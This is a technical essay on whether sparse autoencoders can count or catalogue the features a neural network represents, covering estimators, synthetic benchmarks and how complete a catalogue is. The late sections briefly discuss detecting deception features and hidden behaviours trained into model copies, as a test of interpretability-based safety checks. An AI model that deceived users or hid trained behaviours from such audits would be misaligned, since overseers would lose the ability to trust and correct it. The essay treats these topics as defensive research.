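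The threshold can also determine whether a manifold counts as one feature or several. Suppose a network represents a feature as a circle centred on the SAE's constant offset, and the SAE covers it with eight latents, 45 degrees apart. Neighbouring latents then have a cosine similarity of 0.707. If latents linked by a chain of matches count as the same feature, a threshold of 0.70 merges all eight into one feature, while a threshold of 0.71 leaves eight separate features.

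Similarity of direction is often a poor guide to which latents belong to the same manifold. Latents that together span a surface may be nearly perpendicular, and latents for distant parts of a curve can point in different directions. Bhalla and colleagues tested five ways of grouping latents on three manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B (colours, days of the week and temperatures), with three latents from each. Similarity of decoder directions failed to separate the manifolds, while measures of which latents fire together worked best.

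One of the successful measures comes from the Ising model in physics. It scores each pair of latents by how much more or less often they fire together than their individual frequencies and the other latents would predict. A strongly negative score can also indicate that two latents belong to the same manifold, because latents for different parts of a manifold rarely fire together. Even without a list of known manifolds, the method found groups of latents for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as an unexpected group for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

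Grouping latents this way would let a researcher count each manifold once, but the test covered only nine latents. Bhalla and colleagues warn that many latents respond to a mixture of things, which makes the groups less distinct, and they describe the method as a workaround.

### Absorption

Absorption occurs when a latent for a general feature fails to fire on some inputs because a narrower latent already represents the feature there. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in a Gemma Scope SAE that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short", which has its own latent. The "short" latent includes a small part of the direction for "starts with S". Removing that part also removed the latent's effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

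The sparsity penalty favours both absorption and splitting because it is lower when one latent is active than when two are. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated absorption with four artificial features in perpendicular directions. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 took on the sum of both directions. The team also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

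Absorption can make the same feature look different in two runs. In the artificial example, the absorbing latent has a similarity of 0.707 to the true direction of feature 1, so it would only just match a latent from a run without absorption. If it absorbed two general features of equal strength, the similarity would fall to 0.58 and the match would fail.

The effect on directions is probably much smaller in real SAEs. The "short" latent has a similarity of only 0.12 to the "starts with S" direction, and removing its component along that direction would leave a similarity of about 0.99 to the original latent. The "short" latent compensates for the small overlap by firing about five times as strongly as the general latent.

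Absorption is a bigger problem for rules that compare when latents fire. Suppose two runs each have a latent for "starts with S", with identical directions, but each latent doesn't fire on a different fifth of those words. The two latents fire together on only three fifths of the words. If they always fire at equal strength, ρ is 0.75, and the formula for removing latents gives an error of at least 44%. The latents would fail the test at that layer, though most people would probably call them the same feature.

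### What to count, and at which threshold

These problems have no single solution, because a researcher can reasonably count three different things:

- Directions. Each distinct direction counts as one feature. This suits the question of how many different latents a training recipe produces, but it counts every new set of axes for a shared region.
- Clusters. Latents that cover the same manifold count as one feature. This requires data on which latents fire together, and the result depends on how strong the connection within a group must be.
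- Subspaces. Each region that recurs between runs counts once, whatever axes an SAE uses for it. This removes many singletons but can also hide real features.

The estimate can vary widely depending on what is counted. In the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues, a plane contained 20 features. If each run has 20 latents in that plane and a quarter of them recur in another run, the Lincoln–Petersen formula gives 80 directions, while counting subspaces gives one and counting dimensions gives two.

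Whatever the unit, it makes sense to repeat the whole estimate, including the grouping of latents across runs, at several thresholds. The lowest threshold should exclude matches that would occur by chance. One way to set it, from *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, is to measure each latent's highest similarity to several random latents and take the value that 95% of latents stay below. For the SAEs with 256 active latents, replacing 0.7 with this threshold raised the share of matches from 1–4% to 13–15%. For the highest threshold, the image-model results suggest a decoder similarity of about 0.96, though the right value for language models may differ.

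The result is then a range for each unit, reported with the grouping rule and the numbers of singletons and doubletons at each threshold. If the estimate is 100,000 at a threshold of 0.7 and 400,000 at 0.9, the report should include both. A confidence interval around either estimate covers only chance variation between runs, so it can't replace the range.

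## Testing the method where the true number is known

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so researchers can't check an estimate directly. They can, however, test the whole procedure, from training the SAEs to calculating a total, on cases where they already know part of the answer. An estimate for a real model would be much more trustworthy if the method had first passed these four tests.

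| Test | What the researcher knows | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic activations | The number of planted features, with their directions and frequencies | A supposed lower bound exceeds the planted number, or the estimate follows the dictionary size instead |
| Toy network with a known task | Which properties the task requires | The estimate keeps rising with dictionary size, or doesn't rise when the network learns more tasks |
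| Null network with random weights | Training taught the network nothing | The estimate looks as trustworthy as the one for a trained network |
| Held-out training runs | How many new latents the other runs contain | The true number falls outside the predicted range too often |

I would vary the planted number of features in the synthetic test, for example from 2,000 to 8,000 to 32,000, while keeping the dictionary at 4,096 latents. If the estimated total stays about the same, it reflects the dictionary rather than the number of planted features.

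No one has published a Chao-type estimate for SAE latents, so there are no results for the full procedure, but related experiments show where it is likely to fail.

### An early estimate for a small language model

In 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI company Conjecture tried to estimate the number of features in a small language model by comparing it with synthetic data. The synthetic data had 512 features, represented as random directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. They trained SAEs on this data with many dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties. With a suitable penalty, the SAEs recovered the feature directions almost perfectly, even when the dictionary was several times larger than necessary.

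They then looked for signs of the right dictionary size that would also be visible without knowing the planted features:

- Dead latents almost never appeared until the dictionary had more latents than there were features.
- Once the dictionary was large enough, both parts of the training loss stayed nearly constant over a range of penalties.
- The latents of a dictionary of the right size tended to reappear in larger dictionaries.

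The language model had six layers, 31 million parameters and a width of 256. The SAEs read the 1,024-dimensional activations inside the feedforward part of its second layer. The three signs disagreed for these activations. No dead latents appeared even in a dictionary of 102,400, which would mean over 100,000 features, or about 100 per dimension. The loss fell sharply at about 1,000 latents and had a flat region at around 32,000. Dictionaries of different sizes had an average similarity of at most about 0.4, so the third sign gave no estimate. The three researchers called the evidence for 100,000 features very weak and said the figure was only a lower bound.

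One commenter on the post suspected that the SAEs were fitting noise, which could keep extra latents alive, and the researchers agreed that they had probably used too little data. The same commenter suggested trying the method on data with clearly few features, such as a dozen clusters of points, to see whether it would still give a high count. The researchers had not run such a test. Other commenters pointed out that the planted features all had the same scale and fired independently once their probabilities were set, neither of which is likely in a real network.

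The test for dead latents was also lenient. A latent counted as dead only if it had not fired on any of the last 768,000 activations, so one that fired on noise once in 100,000 activations would almost certainly have counted as alive.

In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge repeated the comparison with a tiny model of width 16, described in *Minor sparse coding update*. This time the plots for real and synthetic data looked much more alike. *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* puts the number of features in a 64-dimensional layer "very, very tentatively" at 512 to 1,024, with roughly 600 that were easy to label. That is 8 to 16 features per dimension, compared with about 100 in the first attempt. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* confirmed the main results with models of width 32.

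Later work has made two of the three signs less reliable. In the largest Sonnet dictionary, 65% of the latents were dead even though many London boroughs still had no latent of their own, while Ayonrinde's SAE design has no dead latents. So the number of dead latents depends heavily on how researchers train the SAE. Agreement with larger dictionaries doesn't show that a dictionary is complete, because small dictionaries tend to contain the most common features, which larger ones contain too. One reader noticed that even in the 2022 synthetic data, agreement seemed to be highest for a dictionary half the right size.

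### Planted features that SAEs miss

The 2022 data had only two features per dimension. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and set the average number of active latents to the true value of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a similarity above 0.8 with that of at least one latent.

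| SAE design | Recovered when all features were equally common | Recovered when frequencies varied widely |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size. With equally common features, the three designs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance, so their failure was hard to detect from reconstruction quality. The data were the same, so the difference between recovering 3 features and recovering nearly all of them came entirely from the SAE design. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

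In the more realistic data, the most common features occurred in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered almost only the common features. If each design recovered exactly the most common ones, the rarest feature it recovered would occur in about one sample in 1,100 for TopK and one in 35 for the others. The 43% of features that TopK recovered would then account for about 99% of all occurrences, so missing the other 57% would hardly affect the reconstruction error.

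A richness estimator's result here would depend on whether the remaining latents recur across runs. Suppose ten TopK runs all recover the same 1,376 features, and the other 1,824 latents are different every time. With 18,240 singletons and no doubletons, Chao2 would give about 150 million features, when the true number is 3,200. If the other latents were the same wrong mixtures in every run, Chao2 would give exactly 3,200, but only because the dictionary happens to have the right size.

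Korznikov and colleagues planted features that fire independently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) added correlations and hierarchies in *SynthSAEBench*, such as a golden retriever feature that can be active only when a dog feature is. Their benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and they recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents. The latents of the best SAE design detected individual features with an average F1 score of about 0.88. (F1 combines the share of a detector's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences it detects, and 1 is perfect.) Supervised linear probes reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not extract.

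This benchmark would be a useful test of methods for counting features because the dictionary is too small to hold every feature. If every run found the same 4,096 features, the estimate would be a quarter of the true number. But even the rarest features fire with a probability of about one in 2,000, so a method could pass this test and still fail on features that occur once in a million tokens.

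When a method fails, the cause could be the SAEs, the matching rule or the estimator. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a perfect dictionary, made of 4,096 planted directions with exactly the right strengths, as a control that could help separate these causes. A researcher could draw several such dictionaries at random from the planted features and apply the matching rule and Chao2 to them. If the estimated total is still wrong, SAE training is not the only problem.

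### A network with a known task

Activations from a trained network, unlike synthetic ones, reflect something the network has learned. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) trains small networks on sparse parity, the task of determining whether an odd or even number of certain input bits are ones. With three tasks of four bits each, only a limited number of features can be useful.

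They compare the problem to measuring a coastline. Measuring with a shorter ruler includes smaller inlets and gives a longer coast, possibly without limit. Using a larger dictionary might likewise keep revealing finer features. To test this, they trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents on a layer of 64 neurons. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or somewhat higher, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01 it kept rising over the whole range of dictionary sizes, which they attribute to feature splitting. At 10 the penalty suppressed the features entirely.

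Their count is not a tally of latents. If pᵢ is latent i's share of the total activation, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Ecologists use the same formula for an effective number of species. A thousand equally active latents give F = 1,000. If one of them accounts for half the activity and the others share the rest equally, F is only 63. In one layer of Pythia 70M, about 21,000 latents were active and F was 5,600. Rare latents hardly affect F, so F could level off while new rare latents kept appearing. The plateau is therefore only weak evidence that a species-richness estimate would level off too.

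Bereska and colleagues trust relative counts more than absolute ones because changing the SAE's settings shifts all the counts, while a comparison between networks under identical settings should be meaningful. Their other validation also supports relative counts. In 100 toy networks that represent 20 features with five neurons, the SAE-based measure had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated directly from the networks' weights. This doesn't show that the absolute counts are right, because a measure that always gave twice the right number would have a perfect correlation.

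The results suggest that absolute counts may be meaningful for very constrained tasks. The feature count F was about 12 for networks that reverse short sequences and 10 for those that sort them, both in trained networks and in networks compiled from a program. Performance got worse when the networks had fewer than F dimensions.

The plateau test would be hard to apply to a language model. Bereska and colleagues could tell that 0.01 was too weak a penalty because they knew the task was simple. In a language model, continued growth could mean either that the penalty is too weak or that many real features remain to be found. A plateau is ambiguous too, since Dorrell's results imply that a strong enough penalty stops the growth whatever the network contains. A plateau would be more convincing if it stayed at the same level over a range of penalties and rose when the network learned more tasks.

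### Chess positions

Board games are closer to language, and researchers still know much of what a network trained on them has to represent. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer trained only on the moves of 16 million chess games, never on board positions. Of the moves it predicts, 99.8% are legal. They listed 768 properties of the form "white knight on f3", one for each combination of 64 squares and 12 types of piece.

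Their coverage score takes the latent that best detects each property and averages these latents' F1 scores. A second score, board reconstruction, lets several latents together represent one property, as long as each is right at least 95% of the time when it fires. Shi and colleagues give the main results:

| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best SAEs | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 |
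| SAEs trained on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The SAEs found some of what the network had learned, but much less than the probes did. The gap between 0.48 and 0.85 suggests that SAEs often split one property among several narrower latents. If so, counting latents would overestimate the number of properties, while counting only the properties that have a good latent of their own would underestimate it.

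Coverage is an average score, so 0.48 doesn't mean that 48% of the properties had a latent. *Alternative sparsity methods for sparse autoencoders* reports a count for the board game Othello. The best SAE had good detectors for 33 of 180 combinations of a square and its state, while linear probes met the same standard for the vast majority.

For the chess network, a total far below 768 would suggest that the estimate is too low, but wouldn't prove it. A probe can read a property that doesn't have its own direction, and Karvonen and colleagues chose the list of properties themselves. The network may divide the board differently. For example, one latent detects a knight on f3 that belongs to the player to move, whether that player is white or black.

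High scores can be misleading too. SAEs for the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, still scored 0.52 on board reconstruction. When the researchers ignored pieces on their starting squares, which are easy to guess, the score fell to 0.01.

### Null networks and false discoveries

The randomized copy of GPT-2 would probably get a high estimate too, because most of its latents are unstable, so a high estimate is not evidence that a network has many features. A better comparison is the number of latents that recur, which should be much larger in the trained network.

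Even that comparison needs care, because a random network still passes on information about its input. Shi and colleagues note that probes on the random chess network scored 0.89 for castling rights, which correlate with the number of moves played.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. For Gemma 2 2B, this SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal one, but its automatic interpretability score was nearly as high (0.88 compared with 0.90). The two SAEs scored about the same on editing what the model says about a fact.

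These restricted latents would rarely match between seeds, so nearly all of them would be singletons. Even if two of them moved as far as possible from unrelated starting directions towards the same feature, their similarity would be only about 0.36. Many would still have convincing descriptions, so discarding latents that lack a good description would not be enough to remove false singletons.

The rest of the restricted SAE still trains, so the results don't mean that normal SAEs learn nothing. Shi and colleagues also cite a test on one task in which SAEs with frozen random directions did much worse.

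Another approach is to control the share of false positives statistically. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this for latents that might carry information about whether a film review is positive or negative. The method works as follows:

1. Give each latent an artificial partner, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other latents but adds no information about the reviews.
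2. Train a classifier to predict the sentiment from all the latents and knockoffs.
3. Score each latent by the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight. A latent that adds nothing is as likely to score below zero as above.
4. Find the lowest threshold t at which (1 + the number scoring −t or less) is at most 10% of the number scoring t or more, and keep the latents that score at least t.

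The number of strongly negative scores estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in an SAE for Pythia 70M and kept 129. This selection meets the 10% target only if at most 11 latents scored −t or less.

The evidence doesn't establish that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, as Enkhbayar describes them. The test only concerns sentiment, so a latent for Greek letters would fail it even if it represented a real feature. The method also models latents with a Gaussian distribution, which fits poorly when many values are exactly zero. It left out the least active 98% of the dictionary, which probably includes most of the rare latents.

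A similar test for whether a latent represents any feature would be useful, but a 10% error rate would be too high for estimating totals. In the earlier example of ten runs with 1,000 distinct features, 200 singletons and 100 doubletons, Chao2 gave 1,180. If 100 of the singletons are false, removing them lowers the estimate to 945.

### Predicting training runs

The held-out test uses the real model. A researcher could train 20 SAEs, use 10 to predict how many new latents the other 10 contain, and repeat this with different splits. The method fails if, for example, its 95% intervals include the true number only half the time.

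The Lincoln–Petersen formula has already failed a rough version of this test. When applied to the first two of Paulo and Belrose's nine runs, it gives a total far below the number of distinct latents found across all nine.

Chao2 is meant to give only a minimum, so this doesn't refute it. Further runs would count against it if the number of distinct latents settled below the estimate. The 96 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained for GPT-2 would allow a much better test, such as using ten runs to predict the other 86.

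The synthetic test is needed as well as the held-out test, because even a perfect prediction on held-out runs would only show that the estimator describes the training recipe. If BatchTopK runs on the planted data produced the same wrong mixtures of features every time, the held-out test would succeed even though the SAEs had recovered only 3 of 3,200 features.

### Which conditions language models meet

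An estimate of the number of features would be credible if the following conditions held.

| Condition | Do language models meet it? |
|---|---|
| The set of features stays the same during sampling | Yes, if the weights, layer and corpus are fixed |
| Training runs are independent | Yes, if researchers vary the starting weights and the order of the text |
| Features have their own directions | Some seem to, but others form manifolds |
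| Every feature above the frequency floor has a reasonable chance of appearing in a run | Unknown, and false for SAEs on some synthetic data |
| Each recurring latent represents one feature | Not in general, because of splitting and absorption |
| The matching rule makes few errors | Unknown for the rarely found latents that matter most |
| The estimator predicts held-out runs | Lincoln–Petersen does not, and Chao2 is untested |

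Researchers can ensure the first two conditions themselves. The conditions about how latents relate to features are much harder to check, because that requires knowing the features. Synthetic data can help only if they resemble the real network, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that nobody knows how many features, or how much correlation and hierarchy, would be realistic. A method that can't count 3,200 independent directions in synthetic data is therefore unlikely to work on a language model, but success on synthetic data is weaker evidence that it will.

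## Stating how complete a feature catalogue is

Some researchers publish an SAE's latents with descriptions, as a catalogue of what a network represents. Kendiukhov published one for Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells, in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026). The catalogue contains 82,525 latents, and Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer represents "at least 82,525 biological concepts in 1,152 dimensions".

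### Where the 82,525 comes from

Kendiukhov trained a separate TopK SAE on each of Geneformer's 18 layers. Each SAE had 4,608 latents, four times the width of the layer, for a total of 82,944. Of these, 419 (0.5%) never fired on 100,000 held-out positions. The headline number, 82,525, is the total dictionary size Kendiukhov chose minus these dead latents. For a second model, scGPT, the total of 24,527 is likewise 12 layers × 2,048 latents, minus 49 dead ones. If the Geneformer SAEs had been twice as large, with the same share of dead latents, the catalogue would have had about 165,000 entries.

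The comparison with 1,152 dimensions is also misleading, because Kendiukhov divides the total for all 18 layers by the width of one layer to get more than 70 concepts per dimension. Each layer has its own 1,152-dimensional space, and its SAE has at most four latents per dimension, a ratio Kendiukhov set in advance.

Adding up the counts from each layer may also count the same concept up to 18 times. At least 97% of latents have a strong statistical link to some latent several layers away, so a concept may well persist while its direction changes. Only 2–3% of latents have a similar direction in the next layer, which, taken alone, could mean that each layer represents different things.

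The catalogue does contain a lot of recognizable biology. Kendiukhov compared the 20 genes that activate each latent most strongly with known groups of genes in five databases, and about 52% of the live latents had at least one statistically significant match. He then removed 50 well-annotated latents one at a time and measured the effect on Geneformer's predictions. For the typical latent, the effect on genes in the matching group was 2.4 times as large as on other genes. These 50 were not a random sample, and a similar test on scGPT found no such difference, although that test had to use placeholder values for gene activity.

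The number of entries also depends on whether the catalogue lists latents or groups of latents. Latents that tend to fire together form only 141 groups, such as one for the cell cycle and one for immune signalling. Geneformer has about eight groups per layer and scGPT about six, even though the Geneformer SAEs have more than twice as many latents. Kendiukhov suggests that biology determines the number of groups more than the model does. If so, the number of groups is more informative about the network than the number of latents, although it also depends on a resolution setting in the clustering algorithm.

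### Four measures of completeness

A claim that a catalogue is 90% complete could refer to any of these:

- the share of features found, which is the number of features in the catalogue divided by the total;
- the share of occurrences covered, which counts a feature once for every token on which it is active;
- the share of activation variance that the SAE explains;
- the share of the network's behaviour that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation.

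Researchers can measure the last two directly. Calculating the share of features found requires the total number of features, which is unknown. Turing's formula can estimate the share of occurrences when the samples are suitable.

The first two can be very far apart. Suppose a layer has the following features, with 100 active on an average token.

| Features | Each fires on | Number of features | Active on an average token |
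|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 token in 100 | 9,000 | 90 |
| Uncommon | 1 token in 100,000 | 990,000 | 9.9 |
| Rare | 1 token in 100 million | 10 million | 0.1 |

A catalogue with all the common and uncommon features but none of the rare ones would cover 99.9% of occurrences but contain only 9% of the features. One with only the common features would cover 90% of occurrences with less than 0.1% of the features. Although the rare features account for only 0.1% of occurrences, nearly one token in ten activates at least one of them.

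An SAE can recover many more features, and cover many more of their occurrences, without explaining more of the variance. In the synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues with widely varying feature frequencies, TopK recovered about five times as many features as the other designs but explained no more of the variance. Assuming each design recovered the most common features, TopK covered about 99% of occurrences and the others only about 55%. These results also undermine the argument in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that if an SAE reconstructs activations accurately, the features it encodes must be present in them.

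A high score for the quality of individual latents is not evidence that a catalogue is complete either. The perfect dictionary in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* scores 1.0 for both its directions and its activity but lacks three quarters of the planted features.

### When 99.96% of the variance is not much

In many language models, a few activations are enormously larger than the rest, and most of the variance lies along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show what this does to the usual measure. If a share w of the variance lies along the dominant direction and the SAE reproduces that direction almost exactly, then

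unexplained share of all variance ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of the rest.

For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 99.9%. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The difference is smaller in some published collections, such as Gemma Scope 2, where the unexplained share is about twice as large outside the dominant direction as overall.

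Measures of behaviour have a similar problem with their baseline. One common score compares how much a model's performance drops when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations with how much it drops when the activations are set to zero. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and by this score it preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. Setting the activations to zero damages a model so badly that even poor reconstructions score well, so they also measured the loss in terms of training compute. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text as well as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

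The parts of an activation that hold most of its variance can also differ from those that most affect the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee's group that split the vectors for various concepts into two components, the smaller of which typically held 6–7% of the variance. When the researchers replaced the smaller component with that of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Replacing the larger component had this effect in 5% of trials.

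### Dark matter and the unexplained residual

Interpretability researchers use "dark matter" for at least two different things. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah uses it for features too rare for SAEs to find. The Sonnet dictionaries had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the model also has information about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah estimates each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features as the roughly 13 million found so far. He thinks rare features could be the vast majority and researchers may never be able to find those below some frequency, though he expects them to matter less because they are uncommon. The argument assumes that the model has a separate feature for each place. It might instead represent a coffee shop as a combination of more general features.

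The other meaning is the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark tried to work out what it contains. They modelled it as three parts:

- features that the SAE has not learned yet, which a larger dictionary might add;
- dense structure, which is present on so many tokens that a few sparse latents cannot represent it well;
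- error that the SAE itself introduces.

To separate them, they used a linear regression to predict the residual from the original activation. In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the part that the regression could not predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active latents stayed the same. Only the predictable part shrank, so they inferred that it must contain the unlearned features.

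Shi and colleagues give the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. With N latents, the unexplained share of the variance is

0.186 + 2.708 × N^(−0.317).

This gives an unexplained variance of about 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. Even an infinitely large dictionary would leave 18.6% unexplained. If the curve is right and the part that shrinks as the dictionary grows comes from missing features, the features missing from the million-latent dictionary account for only about 3% of the variance.

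The evidence for this interpretation is fairly weak. SAEs trained on the unpredictable part left somewhat more variance unexplained than SAEs trained on the predictable part (59% compared with 54%). In some other layers, the unpredictable part did shrink as dictionaries grew. Shi and colleagues also point out that if the regression can predict some of the SAE's own error, the estimate of dense structure will be too high. Whatever the residual contains, both of its parts worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

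Gao and colleagues found a similar floor for GPT-4. They fitted the error as 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084), where C is the computing power used to train the SAE, as a fraction of that used to train GPT-4. Halving the gap between the error and the floor would take about 3,800 times as much computing power. They suggest that the floor could come from unstructured noise in the activations, which an SAE can hardly compress. Shi and colleagues report a test that supports this, in which the error fell far more slowly with dictionary size on random Gaussian data than on GPT-2's activations.

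But the floor depends on the number of active latents per token, which the researcher chooses, so it is not a fixed property of GPT-4. Another fit by Gao and colleagues, for SAEs trained until they stopped improving, gives a floor of about 20% with 32 active latents and 16% with 512.

### Why the residual does not give a number of missing features

Suppose missing features account for 1% of the variance. If 100 equally strong features are active on each token, about one of them per token is missing from the catalogue. The missing features could be 100 that each fire on one token in 100, or 100 million that each fire on one token in 100 million. The residual is about the same size in both cases.

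The residual can also be large when no features are missing. Reconstructions by Gemma Scope SAEs are about 10% shorter than the original activations, so a reconstruction would leave an error even if its direction were exactly right. A missing feature can also leave almost no residual, if latents for other features together approximate it.

### Rare features and claims of absence

The most ambitious safety claims need a nearly complete catalogue. Amodei hopes that looking inside models might make it possible to find out what dangerous knowledge a model has and to "systematically block all jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

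High coverage is very weak evidence that a catalogue is good enough for this. If 100 features are active per token, a feature that fires on one token in 100 million makes up about one ten-billionth of all feature occurrences. Leaving it out lowers coverage by 0.00000001 percentage points, whether it represents a coffee shop or a plan to deceive the user. Yet it would fire about 10,000 times a day in a service that processes a trillion tokens a day.

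Such a feature is also very hard to find. A corpus needs about 300 million tokens to have a 95% chance of containing it at least once. If the frequency rule from the Sonnet experiments holds, a dictionary would need around 100 million live latents to have a 50% chance of including one for it, over eight times as many as the largest Sonnet dictionary had. If the SAE learned such a latent, the usual test would probably class it as dead.

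How strongly a failed search suggests that a feature is absent depends on how often the search finds features that exist. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a network has a certain feature. If the search finds 60% of existing features, as the largest Sonnet dictionary did for London's boroughs, then finding nothing lowers the chance to 29%. If it finds 99%, the chance falls to 1%.

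Nobody has measured this rate for the features that matter most to safety. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that Templeton and colleagues measured how often a concept is present when its latent fires, but not how likely an SAE is to find an important feature. Of the 22 safety-related latents listed for the smallest Sonnet dictionary, the post finds counterparts for only 7 in the list for the largest. One commenter replied that the published lists are probably not exhaustive and was 80% confident of finding at least some of the other 15 in the full dictionary. The 7 in 22 is therefore a poor estimate of the detection rate.

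A claim that "no such feature was found" would be much stronger if the researchers had done the following:

1. Decide before searching what would count as finding the feature.
2. Train and search SAEs on text in which the feature should be active. A commenter on the same post had trained an SAE only on chess data and found that all its features were about chess. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) develops specialized SAEs for rare concepts. For deception, stories about liars would not be enough, because the feature of interest might be active only when the model itself is deceiving someone.
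3. Test the search on features of similar rarity that are known to exist. For example, one team could train hidden behaviours into copies of the model, and a second team could try to find them without knowing what they are.
4. Use several training runs and SAE designs, and also linear probes. In the chess network, probes found far more of the board than any SAE did.

Even then, the result would apply only to the layers and the kinds of text that the researchers searched.

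Kendiukhov's main negative finding shows how easily these steps get left out. Some genes, called transcription factors, regulate others. Kendiukhov checked 48 of them to see whether suppressing the gene changed latents associated with the genes it is known to regulate, and found that it did for only three. SAEs trained on more varied cells raised the number to five, and Kendiukhov concluded that the limitation is in Geneformer, not the SAEs. That may be right, but the SAEs all had the same design and could have missed the same features. The study also doesn't estimate how often the test would succeed if Geneformer did represent the regulation, and the database of known targets is incomplete.

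### Using an incomplete catalogue

Many uses of a catalogue don't depend on completeness. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that his team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to understand models completely and now prefers work it can test on today's models, using tasks connected to specific safety goals. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda also doubts that current research, on interpretability or anything else, will produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems, though he still considers interpretability a valuable tool.

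On this view, a catalogue should be judged by whether it helps more than the alternatives do. It often doesn't when researchers can name the concept in advance. Shi and colleagues cite comparisons in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods at detecting known concepts and at steering a model's output. But a catalogue can suggest concepts that nobody had thought to look for. If a latent responds to security flaws in code, and changing it alters the code that the model writes, the discovery is useful whether the catalogue contains 90% of the features or 1%.

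This seems right for claims that something is present, but claims of absence still need the detection rate. Listing only the features that most affect the model's behaviour, as a compromise, can make the catalogue much less reproducible. Delisle and Tan ranked the latents of GPT-2 SAEs by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 for 50 latents chosen at random. Each run represented the dominant direction with a different set of latents, and removing any one of them left the others unbalanced. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 recurred in the affected models.

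### Wording the claim

The next table corrects three faulty claims. The first is Kendiukhov's. The other two, one about Qwen and one about deception, are invented, but the Qwen figures come from Delisle and Tan.

| Faulty claim | Corrected claim |
|---|---|
| Geneformer represents at least 82,525 biological concepts in 1,152 dimensions. | We trained a TopK SAE with 4,608 latents on each of Geneformer's 18 layers. In each layer, between 4,538 and 4,608 latents fired at least once on 100,000 held-out positions, and 45–59% of these matched a known group of genes. We did not estimate the number of features. |
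| The SAE captures 99.96% of what Qwen-2.5-7B represents in its middle layer. | The SAE explains 99.96% of the variance in the middle layer, but about 99.9% of the variance lies along one direction. It explains 67% of the rest. |
| The model has no feature for deception. | We found no latent for deception in ten SAEs for layer 20, using 5,000 dialogues in which the model deceived the user. The same search found 45 of 50 behaviours that another team had trained into copies of the model. |

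An estimate of a total needs more detail. A good statement might read as follows, with invented numbers:

> We trained ten TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on layer 12. Each run used different starting weights and the same 8 billion tokens of web text in a different order. We counted only latents that fire on at least one token in a million, about 25,000 per run. We treated a group of latents from different runs as the same latent if every pair in the group had a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. This gave 90,000 distinct latents, of which 50,000 appeared in one run and 12,500 in exactly two. The Chao2 lower bound on the number of such latents that this training recipe would ever produce is about 180,000, and the estimated coverage is 80%. With a similarity threshold of 0.9, the lower bound is 320,000 and the coverage is 68%. We do not know how many of these latents represent features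 of the network.

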